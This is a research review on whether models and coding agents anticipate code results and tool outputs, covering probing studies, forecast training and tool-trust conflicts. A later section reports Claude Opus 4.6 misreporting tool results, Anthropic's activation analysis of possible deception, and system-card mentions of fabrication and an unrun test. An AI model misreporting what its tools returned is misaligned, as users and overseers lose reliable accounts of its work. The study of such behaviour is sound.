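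Even a probe that beats every such baseline can't tell which attempts at a problem will pass from the activations at the end of the prompt, because those activations are the same for every attempt. If the model makes ten attempts, choosing tokens with some randomness, and four pass, the probe gives all ten the same score. It can only estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem, which is a measure of how hard the problem is for that model.

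In Di Cicco's data, whether the code works seems to depend mostly on the problem. When the first solution failed, the model got up to four more attempts, with access to its earlier code and the error. It solved only 20 of the 266 problems it had failed at first.

Difficulty for a model differs from difficulty for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on maths-competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes could predict both from the model's activations, and the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its success better than the human ratings did. Linear probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high setting, where a nonlinear probe still reached 0.76.

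A model that often fails at counting letters could represent "this will probably go wrong" as soon as it reads the request for the letter-counting script, without predicting any particular output. Even if that signal predicted failure perfectly, it could be identical whether the script was going to print 8, print 12 or crash. A model that represents 13 as the output predicts a specific result, which an observer can check against what the interpreter returns.

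### After the model reads a finished program

Once the text contains a program, the activations can differ between two attempts at the same task. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used this to hold difficulty constant. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each task, had a model read each one in a separate prompt, and subtracted the vectors at the last token:

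d_i = h(correct solution to task i) − h(incorrect solution to task i)

Subtracting one vector from the other cancels out much of what they share because of the task. The researchers then found the direction along which these differences vary most and scored new programs by how far their vectors lie along it.

They tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the direction to pick the correct program from four candidates for each task. The pick was correct 50% to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external libraries, and 41% to 61% of the time on HumanEval. Random choice scored 27.5% and 30.6%, respectively. Asking the models how confident they were in each program scored at most 41% on BigCodeBench.

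In this set-up, a direction could score well by detecting who wrote the code, without detecting any bugs. The correct candidate was always the benchmark's own reference solution, while other language models had written the three wrong ones. The models do assign different probabilities to the two kinds of program. On BigCodeBench, the candidate to which a model assigned the highest probability was the correct one only 5% to 6% of the time, far below chance.

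A second experiment is less open to this objection because it used the direction to rank several programs that the same model had written for the same task. On BigCodeBench, picking the top-ranked program raised the success rate by an average of 51.1% relative to a single attempt, compared with 32.5% for picking at random. The direction therefore seems to carry some information about correctness.

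However, the results depend on the method. A follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), varied how the direction is calculated, how the prompt presents the program and which tokens supply the vector. With one of the better methods, averaging over all the program's tokens gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. The last token did better on HumanEval.

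In another, cleaner contrast, the incorrect program was a copy of the correct one with a single small bug, such as `==` changed to `!=`. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs was 83.3% accurate on new programs of the same kind. But when used to choose among the benchmark's original four candidates, it was right only 19.6% of the time, below chance. Directions fitted to the original candidates averaged 56.7%. The equivalent drop on HumanEval was small, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

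Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging independent attempts. The BigCodeBench result also fits the idea that the original direction partly detects authorship, since a damaged copy keeps most of the original author's style. The HumanEval result supports that idea less strongly. These models had no single internal marker for "correct code" that worked across settings.

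When a prompt asks the model to judge a program, the activations may reflect either whether the program is correct or whether the model's verdict will be correct. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains separate probes for the two.

### After a tool call

The script in the letter-counting example is also part of a tool call, which can have errors unrelated to the script's logic. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats and colleagues used probes on the last token of the finished call to look for such errors. The errors included calls that software can't parse, invented tool names, missing arguments, unnecessary calls, and arguments with plausible but wrong values.

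Probes on most of the models had AUCs above 0.80 at most layers. AUCs were about 0.06 higher on average for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with around 8 billion, and the middle and late layers gave the best results. The researchers also trained probes on some types of error and tested them on others. Many of these probes still scored above 0.75, so they were not just detecting one characteristic mistake.

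The labels came from a checker that examines the structure of the call without running any tool. The models also chose from clearly defined functions, which is simpler than writing a script. Difficulty could again explain part of the result, because each model made one call per request and some requests were probably harder than others. The test also mixed Python, Java and JavaScript, so a probe could have done better by learning which language a model handles badly.

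*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared probes with a baseline measure of the model's own uncertainty, token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It tested three models on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Under normal conditions, the probes scored 0.62 to 0.70 and entropy scored 0.72 to 0.80, but the differences were not statistically significant.

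The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the probes, which used only the last layer just before the call, while the entropy came from the tokens of the call itself. But the probes were also fragile. Under an attack meant to override the system's instructions, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B fell to 0.43, worse than guessing, while entropy scored 0.76.

### During an agent's run

A coding agent may edit a program several times, and each edit can change whether the code works. Silva and colleagues studied this with two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. Both ran inside the same simple agent program, which let them read files, change code and run tests for up to 100 steps. The tasks were all 500 from SWE-bench Verified and all 731 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers more programming languages.

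The researchers collected 22,714 runs, with up to ten per task for each model, and 79,480 edits. The median run had 52 steps and two edits. They saved activations from five of the 40 layers at every fifth token the models wrote. They also tested each version of the code outside the run, and gave each saved vector the label of the version that existed at that moment.

These are the best AUCs for the current version of the code:

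| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all its tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that used to pass | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes scored low at predicting whether code would parse on SWE-bench Verified, where more than 92% of the labels are positive. For the other properties, probes on the middle layers generally did best. Probes also worked on the benchmark they had not been trained on. There, they scored 0.65 to 0.67 with Laguna and 0.77 to 0.78 with Qwen at predicting whether code would pass all tests.

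First-layer probes give a rough baseline for how well surface features predict the outcome, because the model has done little analysis of the code by then. On SWE-bench Pro, first-layer probes for parsing scored 0.76 with Laguna and 0.73 with Qwen, almost as high as the best layer. They may have detected only the programming language, if some languages fail to compile more often. For Qwen on the same benchmark, probes for whether the code fails fewer tests scored 0.74 at the first layer and 0.84 at the best layer. The gap was wider for passing all tests, at 0.66 against 0.83, so that result depends more on later processing.

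These scores may not measure predictions made before execution. An agent runs tests and reads the results, so the text may already include test failures by the time the researchers save an activation vector. To test whether the model predicts an edit's outcome, they would have to use only tokens between the edit and the next time the agent runs the code.

### Looking 25 steps ahead

More surprisingly, Silva and colleagues found that the agent's current activations contain information about code it has not written yet. For each distance k, they trained a new probe to predict from the current activations which label would apply k steps later. They call the distance at which this works the latent programming horizon.

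To compare the same tokens at every distance, they left out the last 50 steps of each run, which also excludes shorter runs. These are approximate AUCs at the best layer for whether Laguna's code will pass all its tests:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The score falls steeply over the first 25 steps and then levels off slightly above chance. The paper's claimed horizon of roughly 25 steps refers to the steep part. Predictions at that distance are weak, especially on SWE-bench Verified.

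Another, more basic problem is that the published AUC combines cases where the probe only has to detect that the code already works with cases where it has to anticipate a future edit. Labels change only when the agent edits the code, and 8,624 of the 22,714 runs have fewer than two edits. Suppose an agent makes its only edit at step 30 and the code then passes its tests until the run ends at step 90. A probe at step 35 can be right about step 60 just by detecting that the code already works, but at step 10 it would have to anticipate an edit the agent hasn't made yet.

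A rough calculation shows how much of the result could come from labels that stay the same. Suppose a probe responds only to the current label, that successes and failures are equally common, and that after k steps a share f of each has changed to the other. The probe's AUC for the later label is then:

AUC(k) = 0.5 + (AUC(0) − 0.5) × (1 − 2f)

On SWE-bench Pro, this formula gives a drop from 0.82 to 0.65 if 27% of labels change within 25 steps. On SWE-bench Verified, it gives a drop from 0.77 to 0.55 if 41% change. The scores would be evidence of foresight only if labels change more often than these rates. Real labels are less regular than the formula assumes, but the runs are public, so anyone could count the changes and compare the probes with a predictor that knows only the current label.

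A probe could also use progress through the run as a shortcut. Before the first edit, the code can't fail fewer tests than at the start or break a test that used to pass, so both labels are negative. The code presumably doesn't pass all its tests either, or there would be nothing to fix. A probe can gain accuracy just by detecting whether the agent has started editing. When predicting labels for later steps, it can gain accuracy by detecting how soon the agent is likely to start.

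### How much is task difficulty?

Difficulty could explain why the curve levels off instead of falling to 0.50. A task stays equally hard throughout a run, so information about its difficulty is as useful 50 steps ahead as it is 25 steps ahead.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how large this effect can be. The successful and failed attempts that AUC compares can come from the same problem or from different ones:

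AUC = λ × AUC_within + (1 − λ) × AUC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A predictor that uses only the problem gives both attempts in such a pair the same score, so its AUC_within is exactly 0.5. Its overall AUC can still be high if λ is small. λ is zero in Di Cicco's experiment, which used one attempt per problem, and probably small in the agent study, because the runs cover many tasks.

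Bulut recreated a published experiment in which a probe predicts, after four tokens of reasoning, whether a model will solve a maths problem. Over all problems, the probe's AUC was 0.849. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, it fell to 0.496. On another set of 192,315 answers, Bulut predicted each result from how often the model's other attempts at the problem had succeeded. This method uses neither the activations nor the text of the answer, yet it scored 0.873, higher than any of Silva and colleagues' probes.

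A probe can sometimes detect information about a particular attempt, beyond the difficulty of the problem. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. When the model had written 48 tokens of reasoning about a logic puzzle but had not yet stated an answer, the probe ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same puzzle 74% of the time. But a language model trained to make the same prediction from the text alone did about as well, so much of what the probe found was also visible in the text.

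Coding agents' runs often show visible signs of trouble too. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) analysed 500 runs, of which 123 failed. The failed runs went through the editing loop 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 for successful ones, and their error rate for edits was 31%, compared with 12%. A monitor that counted failed edits might therefore predict a bad result without access to the activations.

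### Which controls are missing?

Besides shuffling the labels, Silva and colleagues ran three checks on their probes. They kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probes couldn't memorise which tasks the agent solves. They tested the probes across benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the probes relied on details of one collection of tasks. They also repeated the look-ahead experiment for distances of up to 15 steps, which let them keep 90% to 99% of the runs, and the curve had the same shape.

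A probe that detects difficulty could pass all of these checks, including the one with shuffled labels. Signs that a task is hard, such as confusing error messages or repeated failed edits, can carry over to new tasks and even to a new benchmark. The checks also don't separate future edits from the current state of the code.

The existing data would allow a stricter test. Researchers could use only positions where the agent will make an edit before the step being predicted, and compare runs of the same task that have the same current label. To control for progress, they could shuffle labels only among positions at the same step, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does for positions in written reasoning. A baseline would predict from the visible record, including test results and the number of edits so far. If a probe beat that baseline, the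 activations would hold information, not explained by the task or the record, about whether the coming edit will work.

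## Do coding agents forecast what their tools will return?

Probes are an indirect way to learn what an agent expects. A more direct way is to have the agent write a forecast before it acts, then compare the forecast with the tool's response. Coding agents don't normally do this. *ANTE* ("Anticipate, Then Execute"; Ge, Ruan et al., 2026) trained agents to write a forecast before every action and used the results to correct the forecasts. Code World Model also learned to predict what programs do, but its reinforcement learning didn't check those predictions.

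### What the agent writes

An ANTE agent gets a bug report and a copy of the software project. At each step it writes one message, which contains some reasoning, a short block in a fixed format and one tool call. The block has three parts:

- A one-sentence summary of what the agent has established and what is still broken.
- A forecast with two fields. One gives the outcome of the check that the action runs: pass, fail or not applicable. The other says whether the command will exit cleanly.
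- A decision to trust the forecast or to abstain, which means waiting for the real result before relying on it.

Trust refers to the forecast, so an agent that is confident a test will fail should choose "trust".

Suppose a user complains that the letter-counting script with the off-by-one error prints the wrong total. The agent might write a check that compares the script's output with the correct total, 13. The agent should forecast "fail" before repairing the loop and "pass" afterwards. Neither forecast specifies the number the faulty script prints, which is 8.

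The agent writes the block containing its forecast before it writes the command for the tool call, although its reasoning usually describes what it is about to do.

### Two kinds of action

Ge and colleagues divide actions into epistemic and pragmatic ones. They count an action as epistemic only if it runs a test or a script that reproduces the bug, because the output can then settle whether the code works. Everything else is pragmatic, including editing a file, opening one and searching the code, even though an agent does the last two purely to learn something rather than to change anything.

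For a pragmatic action, the agent enters "not applicable" for the check and forecasts only whether the command will exit without an error. It never has to predict what a file contains or what a search will find.

Software sorts the actions and reads the outcome from the tool's response, so any test script the agent writes must end by printing a pass or fail verdict. In the first-stage training data, 20.8% of the steps were epistemic and 13.1% produced a readable verdict. The accuracy figures for ANTE's forecasts cover only steps with a readable verdict.

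### How execution corrects the forecasts

In the first stage, the agent learned to imitate 12,500 successful runs by stronger models. The researchers replaced the forecasts in those runs with the actual results wherever the software could read them. As a result, some of the forecasts the agent learned from contained information that nobody could have had when the forecast was made. The decisions in this data followed a fixed rule of abstaining on every epistemic step.

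The second stage used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task. The real outcome became the training target for the words of the forecast. On steps with a readable verdict, the decision also earned a small reward or penalty:

| Decision | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Forecast right, clean exit | +0.05 |
| Trust | Forecast right, command crashed | 0 |
| Trust | Forecast wrong | −0.0625 |
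| Abstain | Any | −0.02 |

Suppose the command exits cleanly and the forecast is right with probability q. The average reward for trusting it is then

0.05q − 0.0625(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 0.56, but it exceeds the −0.02 for abstaining whenever q is above 0.38. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore trust some forecasts that are more likely to be wrong than right, so choosing "trust" does not show that the agent is highly confident.

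Training also uses these rewards to give credit to individual steps. Before some rescaling, a step's extra credit is

W − ½(V + Q)

where W is the sum of the decision rewards from that step to the end of the run. V is the average of W over all steps with the same forecast in the eight attempts, and Q is the average over those that also made the same decision. A step gains credit if the agent's later decisions turned out better than they usually did after the same forecast.

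### How accurate are the forecasts?

The largest agent, which has 32 billion parameters, went from 44% correct forecasts to 69% during reinforcement learning. It had already been trained to imitate the successful runs when it scored 44%. Ge and colleagues give no figure for the model before this imitation training, or for a predictor that always gives the same answer.

The imitation data gives a rough estimate of how accurate a constant guess would be. It contains 26,751 forecasts of "pass" and 15,925 of "fail". About 12,500 of these belong to the final step of a run, where the agent submits its work, and nearly all of those are presumably "pass" because the runs were successful. Without these final steps, roughly 14,250 passes and 15,900 fails remain, so always answering "fail" would be right about 53% of the time. If the agent's own runs have a similar mix, 44% accuracy is no better than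 a constant guess and 69% is clearly better.

An agent could also forecast "fail" until it has edited the code and "pass" from then on. To follow this rule, it only needs to know that the user has reported a bug and that it intends to fix it, not what the code does. The rule would be a useful baseline because its forecasts reflect the agent's goal rather than a prediction about its program.

Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in forecasting, because the agent chooses what to run. Ge and colleagues illustrate the agent's progress with a bug in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Before reinforcement learning, the agent forecast that its test script would fail and exit with an error, but the script passed cleanly. Four steps later it repeated the forecast and was wrong again. After training, it made the same forecast about a different version of the script and was right,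 so the improvement may lie in the script rather than the forecasting. The share of steps with a scored forecast stayed about the same, so the agent did not raise its accuracy by avoiding steps where its forecast could be scored.

Forecasts of whether a whole run has solved its task provide better evidence. They were right 73.2% of the time, compared with about 57% for always forecasting success, since the agent solved about that share of its tasks. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, which another team trained to judge such runs, scored 58.4%, or 63.2% when it could see the correct fix. However, the agent has often seen its own test results by the end of a run, so these forecasts are partly judgments about the past.

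### Do the forecasts help?

Ge and colleagues compared ANTE with agents that learned from the same recorded runs, with some or all of the block removed. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved after reinforcement learning:

| What the agent writes and how it is trained | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and tool calls only | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| With the summary | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
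| With the full block, but no rewards for decisions | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| Full ANTE | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |

The largest ANTE agent beats the plain one by 6.2 percentage points. The summary accounts for 1.4 of those points, the forecast and decision for 1.8, and the rewards and step credit for 3.0. At the two smaller sizes, adding the forecast and decision to the summary gained only 0.2 points. Writing and correcting forecasts therefore seems to help little on its own, and much of the benefit comes from using them to reward individual steps.

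The results before reinforcement learning support this. The 32-billion-parameter forecasting agent solved 46.4% of tasks when it wrote the full block and 48.8% when the prompt didn't ask for the block. The plain agent solved 45.8%, and the one with a summary solved 48.2%.

The agent can also use its forecasts to choose its next step. If it abstains or forecasts a failure, it can draft three alternatives, rank all four steps by their forecasts and execute only the highest-ranked one. This added 1.4 points for the smallest agent, 2.4 for the middle one and 0.6 for the largest. A random choice among the four steps would be a useful comparison, because the chosen step can help even when its forecast is wrong. In one run, on a bug in the web framework Django, the agent chose a test script that it expected to pass. The script failed, which confirmed the bug, and the agent then fixed it.

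Learning to forecast verdicts made little difference to exact output prediction. On CRUXEval, ANTE predicted 85.4% of outputs correctly with written reasoning, compared with 83.6% for the plain agent.

### How predictable is a tool's output?

ANTE's forecasts leave out almost everything a tool returns. To save time during training, *OBSSPEC* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a small model to predict the full text. While a command runs, this model guesses the output and the agent starts its next step using the guess. When the real output arrives, software keeps that work only if the guess matches exactly.

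The agent in the main test was Qwen3-8B, working on command-line tasks such as running a program and checking the file it produces. The predictor was a separate model, Qwen3-0.6B, which learned from the outputs of the agent's earlier runs. In 47,762 attempts, 66.4% of the guesses matched, 30.5% did not, and in the other 3.1% the command finished first. The match rate varied widely by command:

| Command | What it does | Attempts | Exact matches |
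|---|---|---|---|
| `echo` | Prints or saves the text it is given | 1,169 | 98.4% |
| `mkdir` | Creates a folder | 2,943 | 96.7% |
| `cat` | Usually prints a file | 19,544 | 80.0% |
| `python3` | Runs Python code | 338 | 48.5% |
| `ls` | Lists files | 10,681 | 39.4% |
| `sha256sum` | Computes SHA-256 hashes | 946 | 35.2% |
| `date` | Prints the date and time | 412 | 0.2% |

Many of the matches require no calculation. `mkdir` normally prints nothing, and `cat` often prints a file that the agent has already written or read. `mkdir`, `cat` and `echo` account for about 62% of all matches. Python commands make up only 0.7% of the attempts, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how well agents predict what a program will print.

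Even the matches on hash commands aren't evidence that the model calculated a hash. A model this small almost certainly can't compute SHA-256 in its activations, so the matching outputs had presumably appeared earlier in the session, or the command had saved its result to a file and printed nothing. Only one prediction for `date` matched, as expected when the answer isn't in the text.

Montgomery and colleagues also tried competition maths problems, where the agent uses code to do arithmetic and check its reasoning. The small predictor matched 55.0% of the outputs, and one with 8 billion parameters matched 59.5%. Some of these programs check a number that the agent has already derived in writing, so the predictor may only have to copy it.

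The 66.4% measures how much of the output a small model can predict from the text so far. That model has its own weights and was trained to predict tool outputs. None of the figures measures what the agent itself expects, because nobody asked it for a prediction or examined its activations. The agent may have expected more of the output than the small model predicted, or none of it.

The predictor's accuracy also depends on training it on the agent's current behavior. When the researchers stopped updating a predictor after 100 steps of the agent's training, it fell 4.8 percentage points behind an updated one in accuracy by step 200 and 9.1 points behind by step 500.

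The match rates give probing studies a demanding baseline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters can predict two-thirds of tool outputs on these tasks from the text alone, so a probe that recovered the same share from an agent's activations would only match this baseline.

### Predicting whole responses

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tools. They trained two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, to simulate an agent's environment in seven settings, including terminals, software projects, search engines and phone apps. Given the agent's actions and the environment's responses so far, each model reasons in writing and then produces the next response.

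The researchers tested the models on 2,170 responses from real agent runs. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Computed results had to match exactly, as did file contents that the model could know, while details such as timestamps only had to be plausible. The scores below, which run from 0 to 100, are average ratings, not percentages of correct predictions.

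| Model | Terminal | Software projects | Search | All seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 46.1 | 47.6 | 26.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 54.0 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 55.3 | 64.4 | 30.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 37.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 35.1 | 56.6 |

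GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the specially trained models, so general models can already predict a fair amount about tool responses when asked. Search results were the hardest to predict, probably because they depend on web pages the model hasn't seen.

Zuo and colleagues also looked for unprompted predictions. They read the reasoning of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent as it worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and picked out the turns where it predicted what the environment would do next. These predictions matched what happened 69.9% of the time before any training in predicting environment responses, and 78.3% of the time after reinforcement learning on such predictions.

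Agents sometimes forecast what their tools will return without being told to, and those forecasts are usually right. But the figures cover only turns with an explicit prediction, which agents may be more likely to write when the outcome is obvious. Predictions also counted as correct if they agreed with the output in meaning, a standard that vague predictions can meet more easily than precise ones.

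In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages to the list's address. Before the extra training, the agent reasoned that the server would decide where to send a message before checking the recipient. It kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first and reject an unknown one, so it added the list's address to the known recipients and solved the task.

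The same training raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 33.3% to 39.6%. Zuo and colleagues attribute such gains to better prediction before acting. That is plausible, but the training may also have taught the agent more about how software such as mail servers behaves, which would improve both its predictions and its actions without one causing the other.

Giving an agent another model's forecasts doesn't necessarily help much. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a separate model to predict the response to each action that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed. When Claude could read these predictions and reconsider, its success rate rose from 54.6% to 58.5% on simulated science tasks and from 72.7% to 73.1% on web tasks. Claude may already have expected most of the responses, or knowing them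 may not have been useful. Predictions of failure or lack of progress were more likely to change Claude's action. In a sample, they made up 76.8% of the predictions that led to a change and 29.0% of those that didn't.

### Written forecasts and unprompted expectations

The agent writes ANTE forecasts because the format requires them, and training has corrected them against real results. It also writes each forecast after some reasoning, so the forecast can draw on many forward passes. An expectation that forms unprompted in the activations has no format requirement, training against real results, or written reasoning behind it. The predictions in the Qwen agent's reasoning are closer to such an expectation because no format requires them, but they also depend on written reasoning.

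Once an agent has written a forecast, a probe can also pick up the prediction from that text. To find an expectation that the agent has not yet written down, researchers would have to probe activations from before the forecast and check that the agent's earlier reasoning doesn't already state or imply the prediction.

ANTE, ObsSpec and Qwen-AgentWorld all compare text with results, but none compares a written forecast with activations, so they do not show whether training creates an expectation or teaches the model to report one it already had. ANTE's plain agent would be a good comparison because it learned from the same runs and tool calls without the forecasts. If probes could predict test results equally well from both agents' activations before either had written a forecast, then forecast training probably taught the agent mainly to report what it already represented.

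## What happens when a tool's result contradicts the model's expectation?

Agents seldom write predictions unless a prompt requires them, but a model's reaction to a wrong result may also reveal what it expected. Suppose a researcher rigs the interpreter to print 14 for the letter-counting script, and the model then writes to the user that the script printed 13. Neither the script nor the tool's output contains 13, so the model probably computed it. If it did so before the result arrived, it had predicted the output and reported its prediction instead of the 14 it received.

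A model that reports 13 when the tool returned 14 may have predicted 13 before the call, but it could also have worked it out afterwards. The script is still in the text when the model reads 14, and each token of its reply takes a new forward pass, so it can redo the calculation. A model that reasons in writing may have written 13 before the call and copied it. Some misreports may be slips, especially when the two numbers differ by one digit. Doubt about the tool could make a model either recalculate or prefer an answer it already had.

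If a tool returns 14 and the model reports 14, the model may still have expected 13 and deferred to the tool. How often models override their tools therefore depends both on whether they expected a particular result and on how much they trust the tool.

### Misreported results in Claude Opus 4.6

The best evidence about timing is the episode from the section on program values, in which a tool returned 492 but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer, 491, and claimed that the tool had returned it. This was part of a wider pattern that Anthropic found in automated tests of the model's behaviour. When a tool returned an inaccurate or surprising result, the model would misreport it, typically claiming that the tool had returned the more expected one.

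Anthropic's first analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers checked whether the model was lying on purpose. The attribution graph traced the model's reported answer, 491, to a value it had computed before calling the tool, which suggests that it wasn't. This is also evidence against the model having recalculated after seeing the tool's result, 492, though an attribution graph captures only part of what a network does.

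The episode may also be closer to output prediction than a typical maths problem is. Anthropic says the model computed its answer over "the description of the program earlier in the prompt", so the task apparently involved working out what a program returns. But the user supplied that description, so the episode doesn't show that the model predicts the output of scripts it writes itself.

The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. The researchers interpreted them using an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. For the token after "491", its descriptions mentioned a "deceptive response" and an attempt to give a subtly wrong answer. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, which produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model recognised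 that its report was misleading only after writing it, and had not set out to deceive.

The evidence for that recognition is weaker than the evidence for the earlier computation. Both numbers were in the text by then, so the model could have detected the mismatch by comparing them. Users also ask "are you sure?" about correct answers, and Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a conversation in which the model faithfully reported 492. Activation oracles can also get details wrong. In Anthropic's demonstration, the oracle's description misquotes a line of verse.

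Later system cards add little about the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists misrepresented tool results among the problems seen during training, but gives no rate and no analysis of activations. The tests for Mythos Preview also cover the opposite error, in which a model falsely claims to have made up information that a tool returned.

Two more recent cards have no section on misreported tool results. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's honesty in agentic work as "markedly improved", though it labels some examples of the model's shortcomings "Fabrication". Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a case in which the model concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security problem.

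### Ignoring a tool that is right

The tool was wrong in the Opus 4.6 episode, but models also override tools that are right. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models that solve maths problems by alternating between written reasoning and Python code. The researchers used a language model to check more than 32,000 cases for conflicts between the reasoning and the tool's output. Between 40% and 60% of the cases with a wrong final answer contained a conflict, and in more than half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning over the tool's output.

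The researchers call an error "Tool Ignored" if the tool's output was correct but the model still gave a wrong answer from its own reasoning. They tested four models on four sets of problems, and these errors made up at least 15% of each model's errors on every set.

One of the problems asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. If u stands for x², the squared distance to a point on the curve is

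u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81

This is smallest when u is 16, which gives 17. The tool returned 17, but the model had already reasoned to 18 and gave 18 as its final answer.

The model got 18 from somewhere other than the tool, but it may have written the code as an independent check, without predicting what it would print. These models reason in writing both before and after they call the interpreter, and the published percentages don't separate answers reached before the result from those reached after it. The 15% is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often models ignore correct outputs overall.

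The same study has some evidence about what the model represents while it writes the code. Xu and colleagues calculated a confidence score for each piece of code:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the code, and each p is the highest probability the model assigned to any token at that position. If C was above a threshold, software inserted an instruction to accept the tool's result, and otherwise one to reconsider the reasoning and the code. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models.

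The model's probabilities therefore seem to contain some information about whether the code will give a trustworthy result. But C measures the probability the model assigns to the next piece of code, and a model could assign high probability to every token without predicting what the script will print. At most, the model is weakly predicting whether the code will work.

### When a tool contradicts a remembered fact

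Small models behave very differently when the conflict is about a fact. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, put 542 factual questions to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first asked for an answer without a tool and required a best guess. They then presented the same question along with a tool result that they had made either right or wrong. These are the results for the four models with training in following instructions:

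| Model | Only the model was right: kept its answer | Only the tool was right: followed the tool | Both were wrong: repeated the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept its correct answer 21% of the time when the tool returned a wrong result. Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had adopted a wrong tool result and found none that acknowledged the disagreement.

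Someone who saw only these replies might conclude that the models had no answer of their own, but in some of them the activations suggest otherwise. The researchers looked at questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool and that now came with a wrong tool result. They read the activations at the last token before the model's reply, using a Jacobian lens, a method that converts activations into a ranking of every token in the model's vocabulary. For each question they took the best rank that the model's own answer reached in a range of layers. As a control, they did the same with the model's answers to other questions. The median ranks were:

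| Model | Own answer, when it followed the tool | Own answer, when it kept that answer | Answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1 | 421 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 1 | 538 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26,145 | 34,800 | 36,598 |

In Llama and Gemma, the lens ranked the correct answer at or near the top even when the model was about to give the tool's wrong one. A high rank would mean less if the answer also appeared in the prompt, so the researchers checked the cases where it didn't. When the model followed the tool in these cases, the correct answer was in the top 20 in 25 of 26 cases for one run of Llama and 21 of 24 for Gemma. The lens found nothing in Qwen, either because the answer was absent or because the method doesn't work well on that model. Varlamov and colleagues treat the whole experiment as preliminary.

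The study shows that a model can represent one answer and output another, so a model that defers to a tool's answer may still have expected a different one. It doesn't show when the model's own answer formed, because the researchers took the reading after the tool returned its result. Remembering a fact is also much easier than predicting a script's output. A model may recall a person's birthplace as soon as it reads the question, but it has to calculate the output of a new script.

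Other results from the same study confirm that whether a model keeps its own answer or adopts the tool's depends on trust. Two changes affected this choice without giving the models new knowledge about the questions. Presenting the same information as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result made Qwen 35 percentage points less likely to repeat a wrong value, and Llama 11 points less likely. Warning Llama that the tool might be unreliable made it keep its correct answers 13 points more often, but also follow correct tools 7 points less often.

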